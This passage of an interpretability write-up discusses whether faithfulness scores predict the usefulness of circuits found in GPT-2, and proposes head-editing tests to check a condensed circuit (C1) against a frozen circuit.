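The correlation of −0.78 shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from one model, one task and one seed, and Seth and colleagues say that the relationship changes sign on other tasks. It does show that a high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is useful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* also finds that, among circuits of the same size from the same search method, the worse circuit sometimes has the higher faithfulness score. In one group of such cases, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance on new prompts by an average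 of 11.75 percentage points.

None of these experiments used a condensed circuit, so it is still unknown how useful C1 would be for work on the original model. One test would be to use C1 to choose a few heads, edit them in the original GPT-2 with the adapter switched off, and check whether the model's answers change as C1 predicts. The same edits could also test the frozen circuit's predictions. The closest existing test swapped the S-inhibition signals, and there the frozen circuit matched GPT-2's behavior more closely than C1 did.
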